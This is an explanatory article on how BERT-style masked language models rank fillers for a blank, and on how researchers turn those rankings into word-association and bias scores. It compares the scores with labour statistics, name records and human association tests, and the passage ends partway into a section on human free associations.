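# Reading word associations from BERT's fill-in-the-blank predictions, and the limits of the method

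## How a masked language model ranks words for a blank

A masked language model is a computer program trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides of them. The best-known example is BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018. For a sentence with a gap in it, such as "The woman worked as a [MASK].", BERT computes the probability that each entry in its vocabulary fills the gap. Sorting the entries from most to least probable gives a ranking. The ranking for this sentence starts with "nurse" and "waitress", but if "man" replaces "woman", it starts with "lawyer" and "waiter".

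The blank is the gap in the sentence, a filler is a word proposed for it, and the context is the rest of the input. Researchers in computer science and psychology treat rankings of fillers as evidence of association. If "nurse" ranks high when the context mentions a woman and low when it mentions a man, the model has apparently learned to link nursing with women. The method is inexpensive and needs no human participants, and anyone can try it on a new sentence in seconds. How much the rankings can show depends on where the probabilities come from.

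### The training exercise

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) adapted its fill-in-the-blank exercise from the cloze task, which Wilson Taylor proposed in 1953 to measure the readability of a passage by removing words and seeing how well people restore them. BERT does the same on a very large scale, but with tokens instead of words. Software first cuts the text into these tokens, which are the entries of a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. A token may be a whole word, a punctuation mark or a fragment, since rarer words are split into several pieces.

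For each stretch of text, the training procedure picks 15% of the token positions at random. It replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with the special symbol [MASK], swaps 10% for random tokens, and leaves 10% unchanged. In an example from Devlin and colleagues, the procedure picks the last word of "my dog is hairy". The model then has to predict "hairy", usually from "my dog is [MASK]" but occasionally from "my dog is apple" or the original sentence.

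Training uses this mixture because the symbol [MASK] never appears in the tasks for which most people later use the model, and a model that had learned to predict words only at that symbol would do worse on them. Any visible word might be a random substitute, so training pushes the model to predict what each word in the sentence should be, given the others. The random swaps affect only 1.5% of all tokens, too few to do noticeable harm.

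After each prediction, the procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the original token. The penalty is near zero when the model confidently predicts the original token and large when it confidently predicts a different one. The original text supplies the correct answers, so no human has to label it. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) writes the training objective as the sum of these penalties over all the hidden positions, averaged over the training text. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, 110 million of them in the smaller version of BERT, to reduce the total.

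The original BERT was trained for a million steps, or about 40 passes over 3.3 billion words. About 800 million came from BooksCorpus, a collection of unpublished books, and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia without its lists, tables and headers. BERT was also trained to judge whether one passage follows another, which is not directly used in filling blanks.

Unlike the GPT family of models, BERT uses the text on both sides of the blank. A left-to-right model predicts each token only from the earlier ones, so it would have no context for the blank in "[MASK] works as a nurse." BERT's accuracy also depends heavily on how much of the text is visible. In *BERT Is Already a Denoiser*, Amador Díaz López (2026) had an unmodified BERT restore hidden tokens in ordinary text. It recovered 61.0% of them when 15% of the text was missing, and 24.4% when 60% was missing.

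Later models still learn by predicting hidden words, but with different settings. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, introduced ModernBERT, which trained on 2 trillion tokens and accepts 8,192 at a time, against BERT's 512; *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis* (2025) puts its vocabulary at 50,368. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, replace BERT's 15% masking rate with a mixture of texts that have 5% and 50% of their tokens hidden, and they found that performance on practical tasks stops improving after 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Most such models are used to sort and retrieve documents rather than to write text, and *ModernELECTRA* (2026) still calls their family the "workhorse of production NLP", meaning natural language processing in commercial use. *NeoMME* (2026) cites a matched comparison in which they did better than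 left-to-right models at classification and retrieval but worse at generating text. Some newer models do generate text by predicting hidden words. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, describe masked diffusion as BERT's training with a randomly varying share of hidden tokens, which lets a model start with only masks and fill them in by stages; LLaDA, with up to 100 billion parameters, and Nvidia's Nemotron Diffusion both work this way. In psychology, Bao (2024), in *The Fill-Mask Association Test (FMAT)*, used BERT's predictions to measure attitudes and stereotypes. The 2026 version of Bao's software guide, *The Fill-Mask Association Test*, lists ModernBERT among 32 English models now in use, along with applications from 2025 that include a study of biases about Chinese people.

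### From a sentence to a ranked list

The smaller version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters has a vocabulary of 28,996 tokens. Given the sentence "The woman worked as a [MASK].", its software splits the text into seven tokens, counting the blank and the full stop, and adds a marker at each end. It turns each of the nine tokens into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each of which updates every vector using information from all the others. The vector at the blank starts as the generic vector for [MASK] and gradually comes to include information about "woman", "worked" and the other tokens.

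The last step turns this one vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) gives the equations. The model first transforms and rescales the vector at the blank. For each token, it then multiplies the result, number by number, with that token's stored vector and adds up the products. The better the two vectors line up, the higher the score. The model also adds a few constants, called bias terms, that favour common words.

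Scores can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

P(w | context) = exp(s_w) / Σ_v exp(s_v)

Here s_w is the score of token w, and the sum in the denominator runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total would give 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the probability of one filler can rise only if the probability of others falls.

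The top-k list contains the k most probable words, in descending order of probability. The model's documentation, Hugging Face's *BERT base model (cased)*, lists the top five words for two sentences that differ in one word. The table adds the natural logarithm of each probability.

| Rank | "The man worked as a [MASK]." | Probability | Log | "The woman worked as a [MASK]." | Probability | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
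| 1 | lawyer | 4.8% | −3.04 | nurse | 16.9% | −1.78 |
| 2 | waiter | 3.7% | −3.28 | waitress | 15.0% | −1.90 |
| 3 | cop | 3.6% | −3.34 | maid | 5.6% | −2.88 |
| 4 | detective | 3.1% | −3.47 | housekeeper | 4.8% | −3.03 |
| 5 | doctor | 2.7% | −3.60 | cook | 3.0% | −3.51 |

A word's rank doesn't show how probable the model considers it. "Lawyer" ranks first for the man and "housekeeper" fourth for the woman, yet they have almost the same probability. The top five words for the woman account for 45% of the total probability, compared with 18% for the man. The model's predictions for the woman are therefore more concentrated in a few jobs, which a list of words without probabilities would not show.

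Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called log probabilities, partly because the probabilities vary so widely. If all 28,996 tokens were equally likely, each would get 0.0034%. "Nurse" gets about 4,900 times that, and most tokens get far less. Subtracting one probability from another therefore mostly reflects changes in the few largest probabilities. A filler that rises from 0.001% to 0.01% becomes ten times as likely, as does one that rises from 1% to 10%, but the first difference is a thousand times smaller. Ratios treat the two changes alike, and logarithms turn ratios into differences, which are easy to add and average. "Nurse" is 5.6 times as probable as "cook" in the second sentence, so their log probabilities differ by 1.73, the logarithm of 5.6.

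Ratios also suit softmax because both fillers' probabilities have the same denominator. It cancels when one probability is divided by the other, so the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two original scores. Bao adds that raw probabilities are far from normally distributed, while the logarithms of their ratios are close enough to normal for standard linear models.

### Why associations should turn up in the ranking

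The distributional hypothesis holds that words which occur in the same contexts tend to have similar meanings. Zellig Harris proposed it in 1954, and J. R. Firth popularised it in 1957. *On the Effectiveness of Compact Biomedical Transformers* (2022) quotes Firth's version, that "a word is characterised by the company it keeps", and argues that masked-word training applies this idea.

The training penalty pushes the model's probabilities toward the proportions in the training text. Suppose a certain context occurs many times in that text, with "nurse" in the blank three times out of four and "teacher" the rest of the time. If the model gives "nurse" a probability q and "teacher" 1 − q, its average penalty is −¾ log q − ¼ log(1 − q). This is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.65 at q = 0.9, and it reaches its minimum, 0.56, at the true proportion, q = 0.75. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language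 Models* (2023) states the general result that, in the limit, training makes the model's probabilities match how often each word fills a position, given the visible context, in the distribution the training text came from.

In real text, most contexts longer than a few words occur once or never, and a model with 110 million parameters cannot keep a separate tally for each of them. It has to pool evidence across similar contexts, which makes it more than an index of its training text. Sentences about women on hospital wards, women in uniform and women looking after patients can all raise the probability of "nurse" in a sentence that was not in its training text.

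An older, cruder method, the CBOW version of word2vec, averaged the vectors of the neighbouring words and predicted the missing word from that average. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes BERT as a generalisation of CBOW that replaces the average with a deep network. Averaging ignores word order, whereas a deep network can take it into account, though researchers have disagreed about how much BERT-style models do so.

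Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained masked models on sentences with their words in random order, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on standard language tasks. The models still scored high on many of these tasks, including some designed to be hard for systems that ignore word order. They conclude that masked models succeed mostly because they learn statistics about which words occur together. This result is encouraging for anyone looking for word associations, but the experiment tested the models after fine-tuning, while a blank-filling study uses the raw predictions.

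Those predictions also reflect grammar. In *Perturbed Masking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) hid one word of a sentence, then hid a second as well, and measured how much the model's representation of the first word changed. In a sentence about "social media transitions on Capitol Hill", hiding "media" changed the representation of "transitions" far more than hiding "on" did, though both words are next to it. They used these measurements to reconstruct the grammatical links in a set of short newspaper sentences and got 58.6% of the links right, against 16.9% for a BERT with random weights. In both cases they supplied the head word of each sentence from the answer key, which may have raised the scores slightly. Linking every word to the next one gets 49.5%. *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* (2021) likewise concludes that random masking teaches a model both statistical and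 syntactic dependencies. Many of the words it hides are like "this" in "I like this movie", which carries no opinion about the film.

A top-k list therefore mixes the two. All ten fillers in the table begin with a consonant, as the article "a" requires. The article makes "accountant" and "engineer" less likely because they begin with vowels, regardless of any association with men or women.

### Model, text and world

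A ranking is direct evidence only about the model that produced it. The same model gives the same numbers for the same sentence every time, so there is no sampling error. But most people use rankings to learn about something other than the model, such as its training text, the people who wrote that text, or the world, and each of these requires a further inference.

BERT's predictions are most directly evidence about its training text, since training rewards the model for reproducing the text's proportions. But Bao warns that the probabilities estimate how well a word would suit the blank, even in sentences nobody ever wrote, and are not actual frequencies. Changing the training text can change the predictions even when the world stays the same. Google PAIR's *What Have Language Models Learned?*, an interactive essay by Adam Pearce from July 2021, compares BERT with Zari, a version trained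 further on sentences with gendered nouns swapped. Zari gives "he" and "she" equal probability for both nurses and doctors.

BERT's predictions are weaker evidence about the world than about the text it was trained on. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) treated BERT's fillers as statements of fact and found them competitive with older methods of extracting facts from text, though the model had learned some kinds of fact much more readily than others. In an essay for Google PAIR, Pearce gives an example of how this can go wrong. Asked for a year of birth, BERT ranks 1800, 1900 and 2000 near the top. Round numbers are common in books and on Wikipedia, but people are no more likely to be born in those years. Pearce also compares BERT's predicted occupations for men and women in 1908 and in 2018. The predicted gap shrinks by about the same amount for every job, whereas in reality some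 occupations, such as accounting, went from mostly male to mostly female. Pearce leaves open whether the cause is too little training text, too small a model, or too coarse a method of questioning it.

Bao treats the predictions as a summary of what a particular group of people wrote at a particular time, and so as a guide to how an average member of that group would respond. Nobody can say exactly who is in the group for a corpus of Wikipedia articles and unpublished books. The world they write about also differs from the writers themselves, and "cop" and "detective" in the man's top five look more like characters in novels than a labour force. Bao assumed that the writers were mostly English speakers from English-speaking countries, and checked by giving 12 models the sentence "I am [MASK]." and comparing four nationalities. "American" received 48% of the four words' combined probability,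 "British" 25%, "Canadian" 15% and "Australian" 12%. The four countries have 72%, 14%, 8% and 6% of their combined population. The nationalities rank in the same order by probability as by population, but Australians get twice their population share and Americans two thirds of theirs.

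## From a ranked list to an association score

BERT's ranking for a single blank has about 30,000 entries, too many to interpret directly, so researchers use methods that each discard part of it. Some read only the first few words, some compare two lists, and others compute an association score, a number meant to show how strongly two words or concepts are linked.

Suppose a masked language model fills the blank in "In Texas, they like to buy [MASK].", then in the same sentence with "New York" in place of "Texas", and then with a second [MASK] in place of the state. The probabilities in this table are invented.

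| Filler | Texas | New York | Place hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| food | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| clothes | 6.0% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| cattle | 4.0% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| horses | 3.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| cows | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| books | 1.9% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| shoes | 1.5% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| art | 0.5% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Thousands of other words share the remaining probability, and none of them gets more than 1%.

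### Reading one list

The quickest method is to read the top-k list for one sentence. With k = 5, the list for Texas is "food", "clothes", "cattle", "horses" and "cows". Three of the five are farm animals, which suggests that the model associates Texas with ranching only when compared with what we would expect for an ordinary place. The list doesn't include that comparison. For example, "food" ranks above the animals but isn't specific to Texas, since the model gives it 8% in all three sentences.

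The cut-off also treats all excluded words alike. "Books" misses the list by a tenth of a percentage point, but it counts as absent, just like a word with a millionth of its probability. Again, the ranks don't show the size of the gaps. "Food" is four times as probable as "cows", while "cows" is only slightly more probable than "books".

Words with similar meanings split the probability. The three animals together have 9%, more than "food", but none of them ranks above third. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in the left-to-right models GPT-2 and GPT-3. When the question is which North American country has the most people, GPT-3 correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", "Canada" gets the higher probability, because the unusual spelling gets so little of the country's probability.

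*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this kind of splitting can't change the winner if the total probability of everything outside the answer choices is smaller than the gap between the top two choices. In the Texas example, "clothes" leads "cattle" by only 2 points while the other words share 90%, so the condition isn't met and splitting may have changed the winner.

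Researchers can make list-reading more systematic by counting words over many lists. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) designed a test to mimic the spot checks that developers do by hand. They put men's and women's names in the first gap of reusable sentence templates, such as "[PERSON] studied [BLANK] at college," and let the model fill the second. They took the model's top three words as its answers and counted those that came up significantly more often for one gender. The smaller BERT averaged 3.7 such words per template, compared with at most 0.1 when they divided the names at random. They kept the lists short because some models concentrate their probability on a few words much more than others do, so long lists from different models may not be comparable.

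The choice of k can change which model looks worse. Touileb and Nozza (2022), in *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models*, had nine models complete 750 templates about men and women, and calculated the share of completions that appear in a dictionary of offensive words. When only the top word was counted, the Norwegian model NorBERT2 scored 3.6% and its predecessor NorBERT 3.1%. With the top five words, NorBERT2 fell to 2.3% and NorBERT rose to 3.8%. DanishBERT scored higher than SwedishBERT at k = 1, slightly lower at k = 5 and higher again at k = 10. Two other models scored close to zero, but Touileb and Nozza found that they mostly produced punctuation and other nonsense, which would not appear in a dictionary of offensive words.

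*FairBelief* (2024) plotted the same kind of score against k for several families of models and found that it levelled off after about the 20th word. This is partly because a 21st word can't change an average of 20 words much, so a flat curve doesn't mean that the later words resemble the earlier ones.

### Comparing two lists

Google PAIR's essay lets readers change one word of a sentence and see how BERT's predictions shift. When the sentence is about what people in Texas like to buy, the top predictions include cattle and horses, while for New York they include clothes, books and art. The essay also compares first names. BERT predicts that people called Elsie are older than people called Lauren, and it predicts more typically masculine jobs for Jim than for Jane.

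This comparison provides a control that a single list lacks. The two sentences differ only in the place or the name, so a word that suits any sentence about shopping should rank high in both lists, and the reader can discount it. BERT's tendency to predict round birth years, such as 1900, also matters less because it affects the predictions for Elsie and Lauren alike.

How much the two lists overlap still depends on k. In the invented example, New York's top five words are "clothes", "food", "books", "shoes" and "art", and two of these are also in Texas's top five. With k = 3 the lists share two words out of three, and with k = 2 they contain the same words in a different order. Someone who looked only at the top two would conclude that the place hardly matters. Counting shared words also ignores differences in probability, such as "clothes" being twice as probable in New York as in Texas.

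A notebook by the programmer dzlab (2022) recreates the comparison with the sentence "in New York, they like to buy" followed by a blank. It plots each word's probability for one state against its probability for the other, but only for words in both top-k lists. With the invented numbers and k = 5, the plot would include "food" and "clothes" but omit "cattle", "horses", "books" and "art", which best distinguish the two places. Longer lists make such omissions less likely, but it is better to look up the missing probabilities, which the model has already computed.

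### Adding up a category

If the question is about livestock in general, it makes sense to add the probabilities of all the livestock words. This removes the cut-off and recombines the probability that was split among near-synonyms. In the example, "cattle", "horses" and "cows" total 9.0% for Texas and 0.6% for New York, a ratio of 15 to 1. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.71.

Card and colleagues (2022), in *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches*, used such sums to look for dehumanising metaphors. They took sentences that mention immigrants and replaced the mention with a blank, as in "the tendency of [MASK] to flock together". BERT then gave a probability to every word on their lists for six categories, including animals, cargo and vermin. They added up the probabilities, averaged the totals over the sentences from one group of speakers, and took the logarithm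 of the ratio of that average to another group's.

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, adapted the method to measure how far a text describes technology as if it were human. They hide a phrase such as "the algorithm" and compare two categories for the same blank:

A = log [ P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns) ]

The human pronouns include "he" and "she", and the non-human ones include "it". A score of 0 means the two categories are equally probable, and a score of 1 means the human pronouns are about 2.7 times as probable. In a random sample of sentences about algorithms, models and similar things, the average score was −3.28, which means the non-human pronouns were about 27 times as probable. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) has since applied the score to public discussion of language models in health care.

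The two studies differ in whether they average before or after taking logarithms, which can change the result. Suppose livestock words have probabilities of 10% and 0.1% in two sentences by one speaker, and 1% in both sentences by another. Averaging first, as Card and colleagues do, gives 5.05% for the first speaker and 1% for the second. Taking logarithms first, as Cheng and colleagues do, gives both speakers the same score, because 10% is ten times 1% and 0.1% is a tenth of it. Averaging first makes the score sensitive to a few sentences where the category is very probable, while taking logarithms first gives every sentence equal weight, including those where the category is very improbable.

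A sum also depends on which words are in the list. A longer list collects more probability, so the difference between two categories in the same sentence partly reflects their lists. In the Texas sentence, livestock leads clothing (here "clothes" and "shoes") by only 9.0% to 7.5%, and adding "boots" and "hats" to the clothing list could reverse the order. Comparing the same list across two sentences, as with Texas and New York, avoids this problem. Common words can still dominate: "clothes" accounts for 12 of clothing's 17 percentage points in New York. Cheng and colleagues checked how much individual words mattered by removing one pronoun at a time, and the new scores always had a rank correlation above 0.86 with the originals. This check is even more useful for most other categories because, unlike pronouns, they have no natural limit.

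### Comparing a word with its own baseline

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, measure how much a word gains in probability when the model can see a second word. They call the word to predict the target and the other one the attribute. To score "he" as the target and "programmer" as the attribute, they proceed as follows:

1. Hide the target, giving "[MASK] is a programmer.", and record the probability of "he".
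2. Hide the attribute as well, giving "[MASK] is a [MASK].", and record the probability of "he" in the first blank.
3. Divide the first probability by the second and take the logarithm.
4. Do the same for "she", and subtract.

In symbols, the score for one target is

association(he, programmer) = log [ P(he | programmer shown) / P(he | programmer hidden) ]

and the final score is association(he, programmer) − association(she, programmer). Hiding the attribute provides a baseline, which reflects how probable "he" is in this sentence structure without any information about the job.

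In the Texas example, the fillers are the targets and the place is the attribute. "Cattle" rises from 1.0% to 4.0% when "Texas" is visible to the model, so its association is log 4, or 1.39. "Clothes" falls from 9.0% to 6.0%, giving −0.41. The difference is 1.79 in favour of "cattle", even though "clothes" is still more probable. "Food" scores 0. Splitting probability between near-synonyms doesn't affect the score if the proportions stay the same. "Cows" is half as probable as "cattle" with or without the place, so both have an association of 1.39.

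For this to work, the rest of the sentence must not reveal the hidden word. In "The lady is known for her empathy", hiding "lady" still leaves "her", which points to a woman. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan, 2025) therefore hides both words.

The score also depends on which word is given and which is predicted. In a single consistent probability distribution, seeing "fridge" would raise the probability of "kitchen" by the same factor as seeing "kitchen" would raise that of "fridge". BERT makes the two predictions separately, so the two factors may differ. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (Henlein and Mehler, 2022) used the score to match household objects with rooms and calculated it in both directions.

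Kurita and colleagues compared their score with an older test that represents words as vectors and compares them by cosine similarity, which is based on the angle between them. Both tests measure whether one group of targets is closer to one set of attributes than another group is, for example whether male words are closer to career words and female words to family words. The table gives the effect sizes for BERT, with an asterisk marking significance at p < 0.01.

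| Comparison | Cosine test | Kurita and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| European and African American, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.00 | 0.89* |
| Male and female, career and family | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| Male and female, maths and arts | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Male and female, science and arts | 0.88 | 0.96* |

The new score found a significant effect in all five categories, while the cosine test found none. But their effect sizes are much closer than this difference in significance suggests, and the cosine test's effect size is larger in the comparison of European and African Americans.

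The two tests differ in more than the score. Many words on the original lists made the template sentences ungrammatical, so for their own score Kurita and colleagues replaced the lists with a few words such as "he", "she", "men" and "women". The cosine test kept the original lists, minus any words missing from BERT's vocabulary. Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues point out in *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) that the significance tests differ too. The cosine test reshuffles the targets, while the new one reshuffles the attributes. Only five of the African American names were in the vocabulary, so the cosine test can divide the ten names into two groups of five in just 252 ways. To reach p < 0.01, at most two of those divisions can give a larger value than the real one. The results are good evidence that BERT's predictions contain all five associations, but they don't show how much of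 the improvement comes from using predictions instead of vectors.

The five effect sizes would have been the same without the baseline in step 2. Within a template, the probability of "he" with the attribute hidden is the same for every attribute, so it adds the same constant to the score of every career word and every family word. The constant disappears when the researchers subtract the family average from the career average. They then divide by the spread of the scores, which the constant doesn't affect.

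The baseline does matter when the question is whether a single attribute leans male or female, because it sets the zero point. Kurita and colleagues tested this on several long lists. Of the job titles among the 1,000 best-paid entries in a Maryland county's salary records, 88.5% leaned toward "he" rather than "she", as did 80.0% of the positive character traits on another list and 78.9% of the negative ones. They concluded that BERT strongly prefers male pronouns. But positive and negative traits gave almost the same result, so the figures look more like a general shift toward "he" whenever the sentence names any trait than like a stereotype about particular traits. The baseline sentence, "[MASK] is [MASK].", contains so little information that BERT's predictions for it may be a poor guide to what is normal in sentences about people.

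Holtzman and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with multiple-choice questions. They also divided each answer's probability by a baseline, but an answer's probability without any context varied wildly. They instead used its probability after a short lead-in from the same kind of question, such as the word "because". With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on a test of choosing the right continuation for a passage.

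The 2019 score is still used, with more careful statistics. The software package *FairLangProc* (2025) includes it, along with a version for more than two groups that uses the variance across all targets instead of the difference between two. Shrestha and colleagues reanalyzed two earlier studies to measure how much of the variation in association scores gender explained. For male-dominated occupations, it explained 50%. For a list of 104 gender-neutral nouns, such as "chef" and "customer", the stronger association with men was statistically significant, but gender explained only 6% of the variation. The reanalysis left out Kurita and colleagues' own data because there was too little of it.

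### Contrasting fillers and contexts together

Bao's Fill-Mask Association Test replaces the hidden-attribute baseline with a second real context. For a filler w, Bao calculates the log probability ratio, or LPR:

LPR(w) = log P(w | context A) − log P(w | context B)

With Texas as context A and New York as context B, "cattle" has an LPR of log(4.0 / 0.2), or 3.00, and "clothes" has an LPR of log(6.0 / 12.0), or −0.69. Subtracting the second from the first gives 3.69, the logarithm of 40, so the ratio of the probability of "cattle" to that of "clothes" is 40 times as high in the Texas sentence as in the New York one.

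This twofold contrast compares two fillers in two contexts. It cancels whatever depends only on the filler, such as how common the word is, or only on the context. Kurita and colleagues' score has the same form, with the hidden-attribute sentence as the second context. Their score is 1.79 for Texas and −1.90 for New York. The difference is again 3.69 because the hidden-place probabilities cancel.

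Bao sets three rules for designing a test:

- The sentence must be grammatical and state the relation under study. "I am happy" and "I want to be happy" both link "I" with "happy", but only one describes how the speaker feels. If there are few items, the researcher should use several wordings. For occupations, Bao used four, among them "The [MASK] works as a nurse." and "[MASK] is a nurse."
- The fillers must be in the model's vocabulary. Longer expressions go into the context, as in "Most [MASK] prioritize career goals.", where the fillers are "men" and "women".
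- Both the fillers and the contexts need a contrast. In "I [MASK] piano.", BERT models may favour "like" over "dislike" for almost any object, so the result means little until the researcher compares pianos with something else, such as weapons. A word like "men" on its own also partly reflects the broader concept of people.

For such attitude questions, Bao also runs a control with the fillers "notice" and "ignore". If pianos score higher than weapons on "like" versus "dislike" but not on "notice" versus "ignore", the difference is more likely to reflect liking than attention.

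Some contexts, such as occupations, have no natural opposite. For each of 50 occupations, Bao subtracts log P(woman) from log P(man), then standardises the results to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An occupation's score measures how strongly the model associates it with "man" rather than "woman", compared with the others on the list. Adding 20 more male-dominated jobs would lower the scores of the jobs already there, even if the model's predictions for them stayed the same.

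Bao repeats each test on 12 models and uses a statistical model that allows for differences between them. Effect sizes need an extra assumption when there are few items. With only two values, dividing their difference by their standard deviation always gives 1.41, however far apart they are. Bao therefore assumes a fixed standard deviation of 1.414, which is that of the difference between the logarithms of two independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Filler probabilities are mostly tiny, and those for similar sentences tend to rise and fall together, so 1.414 is best treated as a common unit rather than an estimate of their real spread.

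The twofold contrast has its own drawbacks. Most of the 3.69 difference comes from "cattle" and little from "clothes", which readers can see from the two separate LPRs but not from the combined score. They also can't tell from the score how probable any of the words are. A filler that rises from 0.0001% in New York to 0.002% in Texas has the same LPR as "cattle", although no top-k list of a sensible length would include it. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting the four original probabilities alongside the score.

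*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) uses only one of the two contrasts. It tests a masked language model for medical text on sentences from hospital records. For each word, it subtracts the log probability when the sentence describes a white man from the log probability when it describes someone from another group. This score is an LPR without a second filler. If a critical word is more probable for some group, we can't tell from the score whether the model associates that group with criticism or gives all comments on behaviour, including favourable ones, a higher probability.

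The same ambiguity affects left-to-right models. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) compared how readily a Llama model continues "Boys" and "Girls" with "are good at math". The average log probability per token was 0.33 higher for girls, which seems to contradict the usual stereotype. But it was also 0.48 higher for girls for "are bad at math". Subtracting girls from boys for each continuation gives a twofold contrast of −0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15, in the direction of the stereotype. Across nine model configurations and four languages, between 17% and 30% of stereotypes produced this kind of contradiction when Stepanova and colleagues looked at one continuation at a time.

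When the figures are converted into a choice between the two continuations, the model chooses "good" with a probability of about 53% after "Boys" and about 49% after "Girls". The twofold contrast gives the direction of the association, and these percentages show how weak it is.

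## How well the fillers agree with people and with outside facts

The formula for an association score gives a number for any pair of words, so the number alone is no evidence that it measures anything. Researchers have therefore compared fillers with labour statistics, birth records, reaction-time experiments, and the words people write in response to the same cue or blank. Agreement is generally good when the researcher contrasts two chosen fillers, such as "man" and "woman", but much weaker when any word in the model's vocabulary can fill the blank.

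### Occupations and first names

Bao used 12 models and four templates to give each of the 50 occupations 48 scores for how strongly it is associated with men rather than women. The occupations' average scores had a correlation of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.85) with the percentage of men in each job in 2021, as recorded by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The averages therefore account for about 55% of the variation in the percentages.

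The list of jobs came from a 2017 study by Caliskan and colleagues, who used word embeddings. An embedding gives each word a single vector, which is learned from the words that tend to occur near it and is the same in every sentence. The study's measure compares an occupation's vector with the vectors of male and female words. Bao repeated the comparison for first names, using US birth records as the outside evidence.

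| Items | Fill-mask scores and records | Embedding scores and records | Fill-mask and embedding scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 occupations | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 50 androgynous names | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 3,644 names | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

For occupations, the older and simpler embedding method did significantly better. From the three correlations in the first row, we can calculate the partial correlation between the fill-mask scores and the share of male workers, controlling for the embedding scores. It is about −0.11, too small to distinguish from zero with 50 jobs. For the 50 androgynous names, it is 0.11. On these two short lists, the 12 masked models add almost nothing to what the embeddings already show.

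The long list of names gives a better result. Most of the 3,644 names belong almost entirely to one sex, so even a score that only sorted them into two groups would have a high correlation. Bao therefore converted the percentages into log odds, which spread out the values near 0% and 100%. The embedding scores alone then explain 63.5% of the variation, the fill-mask scores alone 73.5%, and the two together 77.6%.

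### Attitudes and stereotypes

For attitudes, the usual human benchmark is the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories by pressing keys. Responding faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do counts as a more positive association with flowers. Bao looked for the same attitudes in sentences such as "I [MASK] rose.", with the fillers "like" and "dislike". For stereotypes, Bao used sentences such as "Most [MASK] prioritize career goals." All the effects in this table are in the expected direction.

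| Contrast | Fill-mask test | Human test | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers over insects | 0.37 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments over weapons | 0.43 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European over African American names | 0.50 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Young over old people's names | 0.68 | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| Men with career, women with family | 1.02 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Men with maths, women with arts | 0.44 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
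| Men with science, women with arts | 0.32 | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The fill-mask effects are smaller than the embedding effects in every row, and smaller than the human ones in every row but one. Bao suggests that the fill-mask test may be less sensitive, or that it may be more conservative, since there is evidence that embeddings exaggerate associations. We can't tell which from the table because its columns use different units. The human effects are average differences divided by the variation among people, while the embedding effects are divided by the variation among words. The fill-mask effects are also divided by the variation among words in the first four rows, but by a fixed value of 1.414 in the last three. Kurita and colleagues, who also used BERT's predictions but standardised them differently, got larger effects than Bao in all five comparisons that the two studies share.

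The fixed value lets us convert the last three fill-mask effects back into ratios. An effect of 1.02 means the odds of "men" rather than "women" are, on average, about 4.2 times as high in the career sentences as in the family sentences. For science and arts, the ratio is about 1.6.

Full sentences can also separate ideas that single words combine. The association of men with maths was about as strong for "are interested in" (0.48) as for "are good at" (0.39), a distinction that the embedding test can't make. In the attitude studies, Bao's "notice" and "ignore" control gave almost no effect for flowers and insects (0.08) or for instruments and weapons (−0.02), which suggests that the original effects reflect liking. For European and African American names, however, the effect reversed and became slightly larger (−0.60), because the models linked African American names more with "notice".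 Bao interprets this as a bias in attention, separate from dislike. That may be right, but Bao had no human data on attention to compare it with.

### Word associations that people give

Psychologists have long collected free associations by showing people a cue word and asking what comes to mind. The Small World of Words project has up to 100 responses for each of 12,292 English cues. *WordTies* (Yao, Renwick and Barbosa, 2022) tested whether BERT produces the same associations as people for 3,000 of these cues.

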